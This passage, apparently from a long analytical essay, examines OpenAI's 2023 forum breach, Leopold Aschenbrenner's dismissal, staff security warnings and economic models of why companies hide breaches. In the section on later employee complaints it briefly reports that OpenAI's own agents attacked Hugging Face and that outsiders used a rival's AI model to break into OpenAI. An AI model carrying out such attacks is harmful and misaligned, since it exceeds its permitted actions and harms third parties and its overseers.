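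The case against a confidential report to the FBI is much weaker. The absence of customer data in the breach was irrelevant to that decision. OpenAI believed the hacker acted alone, and its judgment about national security depended largely on that belief. The FBI could have tested the belief, which was a reason to report the breach. OpenAI deserves credit for telling its staff and board, but neither group could subpoena an internet provider or consult an intelligence agency. The remaining reasons not to report were the burden of dealing with investigators and a small added risk of publicity. These might have justified silence if OpenAI had known who the hacker was and had good evidence of what happened to the material, but neither the company nor the Times's sources have said that it did.

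## What did staff dispute, and why was Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed?

When OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach, some employees began to doubt how seriously the company took security. The best-known critic is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team and lost his job in April 2024. He says a memo he wrote about security was a major reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. His account is detailed but comes almost entirely from one interview, while OpenAI has given only a few sentences through spokespeople.

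### The memo and the warning

Aschenbrenner wrote the memo in 2023 and titled it "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to three people who spoke to Reuters for a report carried by NDTV. Neither he nor the company has published the text. The title presumably means that China could take OpenAI's research so easily that the company was in effect doing research for it. He told Patel that he considered OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. The forum breach supports only his concern about secrets, since the hacker is not known to have come close to accessing the weights.

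Aschenbrenner said the colleagues and senior managers who first saw his memo mostly called it helpful. But after the disputed security incident of 2023, he shared it with a couple of board members, and within days the leadership made it very clear that they were unhappy. He had gathered that the board "hassled leadership about security". If he is right about the memo's first reception, the leadership objected more to the board members reading it than to its contents.

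The human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. By his account, the HR representative also said that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He admitted to Patel that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

OpenAI has not given its own account of the reported warning. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times, in the story the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but disagreed with how he described its security. She neither confirmed nor denied that he had received a warning. A month earlier, OpenAI had not replied when Transformer asked about his account. Employers often refuse to discuss discipline in public, so this silence is only weak evidence that his account is true.

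Patel thought the company might have a point if it complained that Aschenbrenner had bypassed the normal chain of command. But he found it odd to treat the directors as outsiders, since their job was to check whether OpenAI was following its mission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *OpenAI #8*, a June 2024 post on the blog thezvi. He wrote that if the story was true, it sounded like retaliation against a whistleblower by a company that hid important information from its own board.

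Only Aschenbrenner has described the warning. HR might have objected to his tone, or to how he circulated a document about the company's weaknesses that would have been useful to a thief. But if he has described the warning accurately, OpenAI disciplined an employee for telling directors about a danger they were responsible for overseeing.

### Between the warning and the dismissal

By the spring of 2024, Aschenbrenner had several other disagreements with leadership. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Aschenbrenner declined to sign the employees' letter calling for Altman's return, despite what he described as pressure to sign. He thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the staff's trust, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board. He also pressed executives to keep the company's public commitments and questioned whether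 it should build essential AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments.

But Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had promoted him only a few months before dismissing him, with a glowing comment from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The promotion makes it less likely that managers had been waiting for a chance to remove him since the warning. However, Sutskever had taken part in the failed attempt to oust Altman, so his support may have helped Aschenbrenner less by April.

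Colleagues disagreed about what Aschenbrenner was like to work with. Goldman (2025) spoke to more than a dozen people who knew him or his circle for *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, recalled that Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing forward Aaronson's stalled idea for marking ChatGPT's text as machine-written. A current OpenAI researcher said Aschenbrenner was willing to anger his superiors "to a degree I found alarming".

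Several researchers also told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had casually revealed how many AI chips OpenAI had to Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, at a holiday party. Two of them said they had overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang denied it through representatives. Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal, so at most it is relevant to how careful Aschenbrenner was with confidential information.

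### The dismissal

The Information, a technology news site, first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It cited one person with knowledge of the situation and could not establish what either of them had leaked.

Aschenbrenner said on the podcast that a company lawyer had called him in for a talk that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security advanced AI needed, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked about his loyalty to the company, his team's loyalty, and what he had done during the attempt to remove Altman. The company found the leak, he said, when it searched his files and messages.

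The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can. Aschenbrenner wrote it a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023 and sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal practice at the time. Before sending it, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and outsiders could not open a link to some internal slides.

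When Aschenbrenner asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He did not consider this a secret, because the company had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year horizon in 2023. His argument applies to the date, but perhaps not to the remark about preparedness, which an outsider could have read as criticism of the company's plans.

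Aschenbrenner said OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document. He said it objected to his conversations with outsiders, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. But he said the people who dismissed him told him they would have given him only a warning if he had not already received one over the security memo.

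OpenAI has said much less in public, so the details of the leak come from Aschenbrenner himself. Goldman reports that the official reason for his dismissal was leaking internal information. Bourgeois said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, but did not say whether these included his description of the document.

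Aschenbrenner had reasons to tell the story in a flattering way. He was launching an investment firm and a series of essays on the coming of AGI, and both would benefit if people saw him as someone punished for noticing a danger early. Patel introduced him as a friend and mostly accepted his account. But Aschenbrenner said he had turned down nearly $1 million in equity because he would have had to sign an agreement limiting what he could say. This suggests he cared about being free to speak, though it does not confirm his account.

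### How both accounts could be partly true

Suppose that OpenAI treated the document as a real breach of confidentiality that would normally earn a warning, but dismissed Aschenbrenner because he already had a warning over the memo. He would then have kept his job if either the document or the memo had not existed. OpenAI could attribute his dismissal to the leak, and he could attribute it to the memo.

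Bourgeois's statement is consistent with this. She denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had led to his departure, but she did not say that the company had disregarded the warning he had earlier received for taking those concerns to the board. If the company counted that warning against him, her statement would be literally defensible but misleading. If OpenAI's position is that neither the memo nor the warning played any part, then one side's account is false.

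If OpenAI found the document only by searching his files, the document can't have been the reason for the search, which leaves the search unexplained. The company may have been looking for the source of some other leak, which would fit its dismissal of Izmailov at about the same time. Or it may have been looking for grounds to dismiss Aschenbrenner, which is how Transformer read his account. The questions about loyalty make the second possibility more plausible, but a lawyer looking for a leaker might also ask about loyalties and outside contacts.

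Izmailov's case could help show whether the memo contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. If Izmailov had done something similar without an earlier warning, then leaking alone was enough for OpenAI to dismiss someone, and the memo probably made no difference. We could infer little about Aschenbrenner's dismissal if Izmailov had leaked something far more sensitive.

OpenAI probably holds records that would resolve most of this.

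| Record | What it could show |
| --- | --- |
| The HR warning | Whether OpenAI disciplined him for going to the board, for his tone or for something else |
| The dismissal letter and notes of the final meeting | Whether the earlier warning made the penalty heavier |
| The request that opened the investigation | Why the company searched his files |
| The brainstorming document and its sharing history | What the outside researchers could actually read |
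| The confidentiality rules of 2023 and comparable cases, including Izmailov's | Whether OpenAI usually dismissed people for this |
| The memo and executives' messages with the board about it | What he warned of and how the leadership reacted |

The warning and the notes of the final meeting matter most. People such as Helen Toner could also help. She sat on the board from 2021 until November 2023 and might know how the directors responded, if Aschenbrenner approached them before she left.

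The most likely explanation for now is that OpenAI formally dismissed Aschenbrenner over the document, and that the earlier warning made the penalty more severe. This fits what Aschenbrenner says he was told, and OpenAI's statement could still be literally true. But the explanation is not established, because it relies on his memory of one conversation and he has a stake in the dispute.

### What other employees said

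The evidence that OpenAI's security was weak doesn't depend on how that dispute ends. Reuters's five sources said that some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and so before the company told anyone about the forum breach. According to the report on NDTV, staff took such concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Reuters does not mention any of these employees being warned for doing so. If others went to the board without being disciplined, OpenAI would need to explain what was different about Aschenbrenner's approach.

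Much of the concern was about how much of the shared code repository each employee could see. Its size and tangled structure may once have deterred attackers, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The same level of access has therefore become riskier, even if OpenAI never loosened its rules.

Three of Reuters's sources also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including "sandboxes", the closed environments in which researchers stress-test new models. According to them, researchers often modified these tools for their own experiments, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had made the tools vulnerable to attack.

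William Saunders made a similar complaint under his own name. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became superalignment, and resigned in February 2024, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), a record of a Senate hearing that September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told the senators that OpenAI had not made internal security a priority, and that for long periods its controls would not have stopped some of its own engineers from stealing its most advanced models. His testimony supports the part of Aschenbrenner's warning about model weights, which the forum breach does not. Saunders did not claim that anyone had taken a model.

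In 2026 employees were still complaining that the company put speed first. Frenkel and colleagues saw messages in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards, and the attack on Hugging Face followed months later. Addressing their worries about what the models might do, like addressing Aschenbrenner's worries about theft, would have taken time away from research.

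These accounts may not be independent, because Saunders and Aschenbrenner came from the same team and either could be among Reuters's unnamed sources. Unhappy employees are also more likely to talk to reporters than contented ones. Even so, Saunders testified under oath and the Times reporters read the emails, so there is good evidence that staff repeatedly warned about security. It is much less clear that OpenAI was worse than its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who has often criticised the company, told Frenkel and colleagues that other AI companies were not much better, and Saunders said that the whole industry had the same incentives.

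### OpenAI's replies and later measures

OpenAI has never accepted that it neglected security. Matt Knight, its head of security in 2024, told the Times that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". By then it had also set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. In 2026 the spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and spent heavily on protection. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Frenkel and colleagues that staff could report safety problems through internal channels, but that the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

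Some of the changes closely match staff complaints. OpenAI says it now restricts access to sensitive work and regularly reviews its internal tools. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One of them said Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that figure.

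In early November, OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint" and said it would more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the announcement. The announcement came after Reuters asked for comment on the employees' warnings, though OpenAI may have planned it earlier.

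OpenAI's reassignment of a quarter of its production engineers shows that it thought it had a serious problem. The move suggests that its security was not good enough for 2026, but only weakly supports the claim that it was already inadequate when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo. The reassignment followed a summer in which OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face and outside researchers had used a rival's AI model to break into OpenAI's systems. Both events involved AI far more capable than anything available in 2023.

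### Openness, speed and suspicion of foreigners

OpenAI had reasons for letting its staff see so much. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely, and researchers like to work in places that still allow it. A colleague on another project may spot a mistake or have already solved the same problem. Restrictions also take time, because someone has to request access and someone else has to review the request. Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI was reluctant to slow researchers down for security because one of its goals was "maintaining research velocity", according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety, transparency rules*. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

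A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why sensible people could disagree about this. Suppose tighter controls slow a lab by one month a year, and a theft would save a rival six months. If the lab cares only about its lead, the controls are worth having if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than about 17 percentage points. Someone who thinks foreign spies are already trying to get in will easily believe the controls would do that, but someone who thinks most intruders are bored hobbyists will not. The calculation leaves out any harm to the country if the rival is a hostile state, so a company that counts only its own losses will choose weaker controls than its government would want.

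Aschenbrenner said there would be far less drama if OpenAI claimed only to make ChatGPT or business software. Ordinary corporate security might be enough for those products. But OpenAI's leaders said they were building AGI, and they told him that security was their top priority. He said they put other things first when security required serious resources or trade-offs. An executive could reply that speed is part of the mission too, because a lab that falls behind will have no say in how anyone builds AGI, but that argument is weaker if a rival can catch up by stealing the lab's research.

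The alleged HR remark about racism points to a different disagreement. A memo about infiltration by the Chinese government can easily make Chinese colleagues feel accused, even though worrying about that government is not the same as suspecting them. The Times reported that, by some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. An American lab that treated them as suspects would lose many people it needs. Federal and California law also forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality. Knight told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle some risks that came with this.

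HR was right to worry that staff would be suspected because of their nationality, but if Aschenbrenner reports the conversation correctly, HR was wrong to treat concern about Chinese espionage as racist in itself. The former Google employee's conviction shows that the danger is real. Screening by nationality would still be a poor defence, even if it were legal, because a lab that watched only its Chinese employees would not have watched Alfozan, the Saudi engineer arrested in October 2026.

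To protect itself, a lab can limit each project to the people who work on it, record who opens which documents and check its internal tools for flaws, all without considering where anyone was born. These measures also work against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password. But they require all staff to give up some of the openness and speed that OpenAI was trying to preserve.

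## Why can a company gain by keeping a theft of its secrets quiet?

A company gains by keeping a theft quiet only if outsiders do not hold its silence against it. In 1981 two economists argued that buyers should hold silence against a seller, but their argument depends on conditions that security breaches rarely meet. If a seller could prove that its product was good, buyers would expect it to do so and would treat silence as an admission that the product was bad. If the same reasoning applied to the forum breach, OpenAI would have gained nothing by keeping the breach to itself, because customers and investors would already have assumed the worst.

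### Why silence should count as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained the idea with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The buyer cannot see inside a box but knows that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but he may not lie. If he promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven to get a better price. By the same logic, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Sellers foresee this and state the true number. Grossman found that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

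Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has an average of about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades, which lowers the employer's guess about the remaining students to 2.45. More of them then reveal their grades, and this repeats until staying silent no longer hides a low average.

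*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hold back some of the data about his product. The result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. If a lab's customers have never heard of a breach, they cannot tell that the lab is withholding news of it.

### Why breaches are different

People outside a lab don't know whether it has had a breach to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. One of his answers was that investors may not know whether the managers have any news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this into a model in which only some companies disclose. Managers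 who have no news cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell them apart from managers who are withholding bad news.

A lab that has reported no break-in may have had no intruder, failed to notice one, or decided not to mention one. A lab that had no intruder would like outsiders to know, but it is hard to prove that nothing happened. Even outside investigators could only certify that they had found no sign of an intruder.

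Under these conditions, full disclosure can't last. As Smith shows in an exercise for students, if every company with bad news disclosed it, investors would assume that a silent company had none. A company with bad news would then gain by keeping quiet.

An investor can restore some of the pressure to disclose by asking a lab in writing about recent break-ins. A lab can stay silent without lying when no one asks, but it can't easily avoid the question while it is raising money. If it refuses to answer, the investor will suspect a serious breach, and a false answer could be fraud. Large investors and business customers can ask such questions before they sign a contract, but the public usually can't. Neither the Times nor Reuters reports whether anyone asked OpenAI in 2023.

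### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Outsiders value an AI lab at 100, or at 90 if they know it has had a breach. One lab in five has been breached. Those labs know about their own breaches, but outsiders know only the overall rate.

If all the breached labs stay silent, outsiders cannot tell the labs apart and value each one at the average:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98

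A breached lab is worth 90 if it discloses the theft, so it gains 8 by staying silent. That silence makes each lab with nothing to report worth 2 less than it would be if outsiders knew the truth. Such a lab could hire auditors to show that it had not been breached, but this would be worthwhile only if the audit cost less than 2. Smith describes a model by the economist Robert Verrecchia in which a cost of this kind is enough to stop unravelling.

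The gain from silence shrinks as outsiders become more suspicious. If they thought half of all labs had been breached, they would value a silent lab at 95, and a breached lab would gain only 5 by staying silent.

Now suppose a hidden breach comes out anyway with probability d. If it does, outsiders value the lab at 90, and the lab also suffers a penalty K for having hidden it. The penalty could be a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of trust beyond what the breach itself would have caused.

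Take 100 labs and let d be 0.1. Of the 20 breached labs, 2 have their breach come out. That leaves 98 silent labs, of which 18 have had a breach. Outsiders see that nothing has come out about these 98 and think slightly better of them:

(80 × 100 + 18 × 90) ÷ 98 = 98.16

A breached lab that stays silent therefore has a 90% chance of being worth 98.16 and a 10% chance of being worth 90 − K:

0.9 × 98.16 + 0.1 × (90 − K) = 97.35 − 0.1K

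Disclosure would leave the lab worth 90. It is therefore worthwhile only if 0.1K is at least 7.35, so K must be at least about 73, a loss of nearly three quarters of the lab's value.

If d is 0.5, 10 of the breached labs are found out, and 10 of the other 90 labs have had a breach that outsiders don't know about. Outsiders therefore value each of those 90 labs at (80 × 100 + 10 × 90) ÷ 90 = 98.89. A breached lab that stays silent has an expected value of 0.5 × 98.89 + 0.5 × (90 − K) = 94.44 − 0.5K. This falls below 90, the value of a lab that discloses, once K exceeds about 9.

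In general, the penalty has to be at least 8(1 − d) ÷ [d(1 − 0.2d)] for a breached lab to disclose when the others stay silent. It has to be higher for every breached lab to disclose. If all but one have disclosed, outsiders value a silent lab at 100, so the last lab has more to gain by hiding its breach.

| Exposure probability d | Value of a silent lab if all breached labs hide | Penalty at which the first breached lab discloses | Penalty at which all of them disclose |
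| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 98.16 | 73.5 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 98.42 | 25.3 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 98.89 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 99.41 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

When the penalty falls between the two values in a row, some breached labs disclose and others do not. A modest penalty works well if breaches usually become public, but even a ruinous penalty may fail if breaches almost never become public.

Real penalties may be far too small to deter silence. In the example, an exposure probability of 0.1 requires a penalty nine times the amount by which outsiders had overvalued the lab. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, notes that investors who sue over withheld information usually recover only part of what they overpaid. In his model, larger damages can even lead to less disclosure. Buyers expect compensation if they later discover the seller hid something,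 so they pay a silent seller more, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the government would not raise the price this way, because buyers would receive none of it.

In Schantl and Wagenhofer's (2023) model, the risk of a lawsuit deters companies from hiding very bad news, but it also insures investors, which makes mildly bad news easier to hide. The model predicts that when this risk falls, companies disclose less very bad news and more mildly bad news. If OpenAI's executives considered the forum breach minor, as their reported reasons suggest, the threat of an investor lawsuit might not have pushed them towards announcing it.

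### Who could bring a theft to light

How likely a theft is to be exposed depends heavily on what the thief took. Someone who steals card numbers will probably use them, and the cardholders will see payments they did not make. If many of them shopped at the same company, their banks can trace the theft back to it. People whose private messages turn up online may also complain to the company that held them. A company that loses this kind of data can expect its customers to discover the breach even if it says nothing.

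When someone steals a lab's training method, customers see no unfamiliar charges, and the service works as before because the lab still has the method. A rival who uses the method may release a better model sooner, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the rival stole the idea, hired someone who knew it or worked it out independently. The rival also has good reason not to tell them. The public is therefore likely to learn of the theft only from the attacker, the lab's own staff or the press, which usually relies on one of the other two.

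A lab can therefore make exposure less likely by telling fewer employees. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who knows of a breach has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. The chance that it comes out is then about 1% if 10 people know and about 39% if 500 do. In the worked example, the penalty needed to make the first lab disclose would be nearly 800 with 10 people knowing, about eight times the lab's entire value, but only about 13 with 500.

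OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting, which they would not have done if they cared only about secrecy. This counts in their favour, although they may simply have thought that publicity would do little damage. A company can more safely keep a theft quiet if it punishes leaks harshly or tells its staff nothing, but this can leave employees less able to protect its secrets.

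A company can also gain by delaying the news. The breach stayed out of the press for about fifteen months after the meeting. A lab that raises money or wins a large contract during such a delay has already benefited from the higher valuation. Some stolen secrets will also have lost their value by then, so the news may seem less serious than it would have earlier.

Once a breach becomes public, the original argument about silence applies again, because outsiders now know that the company has information. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn bad news from elsewhere and managers then reveal that things are not as bad as feared, the managers had been withholding what they knew. OpenAI's statements after the Times story fit this pattern. The company said the hacker's access had been limited but left open whether the hacker took details of GPT-4.

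On a strict reading of Grossman, that omission is a sign that the hacker did take them. It is reasonable to count it as weak evidence, but a company may also refuse to discuss stolen material because the answer would help the thief or a rival. Milgrom's result assumes that disclosure does not itself harm the company.

### What a lab gains and loses by telling outsiders

The worked example combines several costs into a single fall in value from 100 to 90. Most of these costs come from public disclosure and are much smaller when a company reports the theft confidentially.

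| Effect | Public disclosure | Confidential report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation | Customers may doubt the lab's security | Little effect unless the report leaks |
| Recruitment | Some candidates may look elsewhere | Little effect |
| Fundraising | Investors may offer less or delay | Little effect unless investors ask |
| Trade-secret status | A careless notice could reveal the secret or admit weak protection | Helps to show that the lab tried to protect the secret |
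| Investigators' help | Possible, but the hacker also learns that the lab has noticed | Available early, while records still exist |
| Rival labs | Can look for the same attack | Benefit only if the government warns them |
| Government | Learns little beyond the public notice | Can ask for details and compare cases |

Disclosing a theft may hurt a young AI company most by making it harder to raise money. Investors are partly paying for the company's lead over competitors, and a theft of its methods could shorten that lead by months. Investors who learn of the theft might also ask what else the company has failed to protect. Established companies can pay for their operations out of profits, but a lab that needs billions of dollars from investors for its next model can't wait for them to regain confidence.

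Disclosing a theft could hurt or help recruitment. A researcher may hesitate to join a lab that can't keep her work safe, but most researchers probably care more about colleagues, pay and computing power. A security engineer might find a breached lab an interesting place to work.

Trade secret law gives labs a reason to word any announcement of a theft carefully. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. If a lab announced that a hacker had found valuable methods on a forum open to all staff, a defendant in a later case could quote the announcement to argue that the lab had been careless. But a lab that reports a theft promptly and tries to recover the material has better evidence that it valued the secret.

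Another reason to withhold details is competition. Smith explains that companies tend to withhold news that competitors could use. A full description of the stolen documents would reveal to rivals which methods the lab considered valuable, even if it did not explain how they worked. The lab can avoid this by saying only that it had a breach and fixed it, but customers and investors may then imagine something worse.

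The lab also can't be sure how people will react. News that someone wanted its designs badly enough to steal them could impress investors but alarm customers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) treats uncertainty about what an audience wants as a reason not to disclose, and a company faces a lot of that uncertainty when its audience includes investors, customers, staff and several governments.

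The benefits in the last two rows of the table go mainly to others outside the lab. A rival that learns how the hacker got in can fix the same weakness in its own systems. A government that learns of the theft can look for a foreign buyer. Neither usually pays the lab for the warning, so a lab that considers only its own interests will warn others less often than would be best for everyone.

### Why labs do not warn one another

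*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes this problem for AI incidents, cases where an AI system behaves in an undesired way and causes or could cause harm. The organisation that shares an incident bears the public relations risk, while everyone who reads about it benefits. Developers therefore prefer to report good results, and outsiders get a skewed picture of the risks. Several of the lead authors worked at OpenAI. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when executives informed it of the forum breach, also contributed. The report notes that contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

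A year later, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) called this "a classic collective action problem", made worse when a developer can't trust its competitors to share too. Both works are about the behaviour of AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to thefts.

Goodwill may not be enough to make labs report break-ins to each other, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose five labs each suffer one break-in a year, and a lab that reports its break-in loses 3 units while each of the other four gains 1. If all five report, each lab gains 4 from the others' warnings and loses 3 by reporting, so it ends up 1 better off than if nobody had reported. But a lab that stays silent while the others report keeps the full 4. Whatever the others do, each lab is 3 better off staying silent. If all five reason this way, each misses the gain of 1 it would have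 had if they had all reported.

Avin and colleagues suggest that developers could report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require them to share. This would do less damage to their reputations, and an independent body could ease worries that cooperation between competitors breaks antitrust law. But anonymity protects companies less in a small industry. In 2023, a report that someone had stolen design details of a leading language model from a staff forum could have come from only a few companies. Leaving out the details would have protected OpenAI better but made the warning less useful.

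Economists had already studied whether companies in other industries would share security information honestly, and whether sharing would make them safer. The US government had encouraged companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which members of an industry tell one another about attacks and defences.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled companies that each choose how much to spend on their own security. When companies share security information, each spends less, because what it learns from the others can replace some of its own spending. It can still end up safer, because it gets more protection for its money. Overall security rises only if the shared information adds more protection than the spending cuts remove. But each company would like to receive information without giving any. Unless something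 rewards sharing or punishes free riding, companies stop sharing and the benefits disappear.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models companies that also compete for customers. They choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Better security attracts customers, and some of the benefit of sharing goes to the competitor. Sharing is also risky, because the information could leak and damage the company's reputation. Companies that share more also invest more in security here, whereas sharing reduced spending in the earlier model. Sharing is more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes. It can raise demand for both products, so neither company has to cut its price as far to compete.

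That result is encouraging for AI labs, which sell similar products and compete fiercely, only if their customers reward better security. Customers have good reason to care whether a lab protects their conversations, but much less reason to care whether it protects its training methods. The model of Gordon and colleagues is therefore a better guide to a theft like the one at OpenAI. A lab that warned of an attack on Slack could save another lab that uses Slack some money and trouble, but would gain little itself.

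Both of these accounts omit one reason to share, which is that a company that steals any leading lab's methods becomes a stronger competitor to all of them. If a foreign developer can get much the same knowledge from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, OpenAI's precautions are worth less when the other two are careless. Each lab therefore has a selfish interest in its rivals' security. That interest is weaker if a lab worries most about the rival it would be warning, since it may not mind seeing that rival lose its lead.

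### Where the models fit labs badly

The disclosure models assume that managers care only about the company's short-term price. Smith notes that real managers reveal bad news more often than the models predict, and suggests that some want a reputation for being forthcoming, while others fear lawsuits or an effect on customers. His examples come mostly from companies with traded shares. OpenAI had no traded shares in 2023, so it had no daily share price to protect, though it still had to think about its next investors.

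Labs also depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. If these people value candour, silence hurts the lab even when the public never learns of the breach. In the worked example, silence gains a lab 8. If hiding the breach lost it more than 8 through departures and reduced trust among staff, it would disclose even with no risk of exposure. But some employees hold shares and would rather avoid bad publicity, and others may be satisfied once the company has told them about the breach. After the OpenAI breach, some employees wanted better security, which an announcement alone would not have given them.

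A company's purpose also affects which benefits of disclosure it should consider. A company run for its shareholders' profit can ignore how a warning would help other labs or the government, unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's directors were responsible for pursuing a mission, so they had good reason to consider those benefits when they learned of the breach. The incentives in these models help explain OpenAI's silence, but they excuse it less than they would excuse an ordinary business's silence.

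Finally, the models assume that a company with bad news knows how bad it is. OpenAI's executives may not have known how bad the breach was, and a lab that investigates further may find more to hide. In Dye's model of penalties, a seller owes damages only for withholding an estimate it had. If a law worked this way, a lab could avoid the penalty by limiting its investigation, and a thief with a foreign buyer would be more likely to escape notice.

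## What has made companies report breaches, and what is proposed for AI labs?

Companies tend to report a break-in when they expect someone else to reveal it, or when the intruder took other people's money or data. Often neither is the case when an intruder steals an AI lab's methods. Most of the evidence is about listed companies and personal data, so it only partly applies to AI labs.

### Which attacks listed companies hid

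*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before or at the same time as outsiders discovered it. In 47 cases, the company had known for at least two days and kept quiet until an outsider found out. In the remaining 86, the company treated the incident as immaterial, sometimes by ignoring reports of it.

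Share prices fell much further when a hidden attack came out.

| Average fall in share price | Company disclosed the attack | Company hid it and outsiders found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over three days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

Investors may have been punishing the companies for hiding the attacks, or the hidden attacks may have been worse. Amir and colleagues therefore compared the companies' own damage estimates and a severity index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. The hidden attacks were more serious by both measures. But the sample included only 47 hidden attacks, and it left out any that nobody ever discovered.

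If a manager expects to lose 0.72% by disclosing an attack and 3.56% if outsiders discover it, hiding it has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of discovery is below about 20% (0.72 ÷ 3.56). This rough estimate ignores lawsuits and fines, and it treats the two groups of attacks as equally severe, which they were not.

Amir and colleagues estimated how likely investors must think an attack is before a manager will disclose one. They used Dye's model, in which investors don't know whether a company has bad news. When a company is silent, investors lower its share price by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage of hidden attacks. A manager discloses only if the attack's damage is smaller than that reduction. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% after disclosed attacks. If the damage from those attacks is spread evenly between zero and the most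 that a manager would disclose, that maximum is 1.44%. Dividing it by 3.56%, the average damage of hidden attacks, gives 40%, which suggests that managers disclose when investors already see a 40% chance of an attack. Investors are rarely that suspicious of any one company, so managers usually have a reason to stay silent.

Outsiders often forced companies to disclose breaches. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' own summary, gives two examples. The retailer Target confirmed a theft of card details after customers and card companies had revealed it. LinkedIn acknowledged a breach after hackers published its users' encrypted passwords to get other hackers' help in cracking them. Companies were also more likely to disclose if more analysts followed them or if they had stronger governance.

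The effect of lawsuits is less clear. The researchers suspect that companies keep quiet mainly because a lawsuit almost automatically follows disclosure. Yet they found more disclosure in high-tech industries, where they assume the risk of lawsuits is higher. Both could be true if companies fear being sued over a breach, but less than they fear being sued for concealing it. High-tech companies may also disclose more because they attract more scrutiny.

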